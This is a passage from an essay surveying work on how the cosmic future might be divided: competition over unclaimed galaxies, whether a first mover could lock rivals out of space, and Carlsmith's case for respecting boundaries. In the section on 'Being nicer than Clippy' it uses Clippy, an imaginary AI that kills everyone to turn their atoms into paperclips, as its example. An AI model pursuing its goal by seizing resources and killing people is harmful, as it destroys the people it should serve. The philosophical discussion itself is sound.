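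A common reply is that settled galaxies would be easy to defend, so the locusts could never take them. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and so expects to lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value to unrestrained locusts. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas describe a perception that attackers have the advantage in space nearer Earth.

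Strong defences also don't protect galaxies that nobody has reached yet. At speeds close to that of light, a rival whose probes are 1 per cent faster makes up a century's head start after about 10,000 light years, a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. If the first to arrive keeps everything, even a small gain in speed could justify burning a great deal of resources.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. These could include a ban on creating agents with such values, or restrictions on settlement and military growth. Carlsmith also finds the power to enforce such limits frightening, because a government strong enough to use it could become tyrannical or stop all change. A world of locusts might not be completely worthless, since they would need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness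 might come with it. The narrowest remedy proposed is probably a limit on speed or waste, which a nightwatchman could enforce without judging anyone's values.

### Could the first into space shut everyone else out?

A settlement also needs several parties to reach space. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether one country or company could prevent that.

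A leader could try to keep rivals out without force, by filling the most useful orbits with data centres or claiming the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5 to 7 per cent of a $1 trillion space programme, which is too little to keep out a serious competitor. Force would be more effective. A leader could put interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they took off. They estimate that a system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, called Golden Dome.

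Rivals could launch many rockets at once, attack the interceptors or threaten war on Earth. To win outright, the leader would have to hold them off until its industry in space outgrew all of Earth's. Stone and colleagues put the chance of such a decisive advantage at about 5 per cent. They give an 85 per cent chance to the leader gaining a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, and a 10 per cent chance to space reflecting the existing balance of power.

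Which of these outcomes a faction should fear most depends on its value curve. Suppose a faction expects half the stock. If its value curve is linear, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything lowers its expected value by 2.5 percentage points. If the leader's recoverable advantage, which has an 85 per cent probability, cut the faction's final share from 50 to 45 per cent, the faction would lose another 4.25 points. A faction with the saturating curve would lose almost nothing from the smaller share but 5 points from the chance of complete exclusion, so it should care mainly about a guarantee that it will never be shut out.

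Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Parrack expects the United States to gain the ability to lock others out but not use it. Even unused, this ability could affect a bargain between the United States and China, because it would change what each could expect if talks failed.

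### Reasons to share that don't depend on value curves

So far, the case for a pluralistic settlement has been that it leaves most parties better off than a fight. Someone certain of winning could ignore that argument. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* offers a reason that would apply even to them. Clippy is an imaginary AI system that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone because it can use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason to kill everyone, since human bodies produce happiness very inefficiently. Clippy's desire for paperclips is therefore only part of what most people find monstrous about it.

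Carlsmith's alternative is to give other people's preferences some weight of their own and to respect boundaries around what is properly theirs. He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips and fill their own garages and warehouses with them, while obeying the law and treating their neighbours kindly. Most people in a liberal society would find this odd, but wouldn't think it gave anyone the right to seize the warehouses. Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AI systems with unusual aims, and thinks that those already living among us should have some influence over the future.

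This tolerance doesn't protect people who want to murder their neighbours, keep slaves or torture digital minds on a home computer. It also leaves hard questions about who owns what and how much a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor ones.

A strict maximiser would answer that boundaries are only useful rules. Because they prevent wars and make trade possible, a utilitarian would respect them while other people had the power to fight back. Once those people lost that power, the maximiser would have reason to take their galaxies, since any galaxy used for paperclips could hold happy lives instead. The maximiser might still spare the Solar System out of caution, giving up only one part in 10²² of the attainable value, but leaving half the universe to the paperclip-lovers would lose half of that value. As Carlsmith notes, a rule against harming people that gives way when enough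 is at stake offers little protection here, because the stakes are so large.

A critic of this reasoning can reply that nobody should help an agent into power if it would break any agreement once it was safe to do so. Carlsmith suggests trying to be the kind of beings that aliens wouldn't fear if they were about to create us. The maximiser also assumes that its own values are right, as does every rival with a different plan for the same galaxies.

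The two sides disagree less than they first appear to about galaxies that nobody has reached. Carlsmith accepts that these galaxies don't yet belong to anyone, and thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all of them became paperclips, even if this happened lawfully. Respecting boundaries rules out killing or robbing the paperclip-lovers, but it allows others to outbid them or settle the galaxies first, since the galaxies belong to no one. That restraint alone can't guarantee a good result, and Carlsmith adds that people who care about love, joy and beauty would still need enough power to keep those things in the world.
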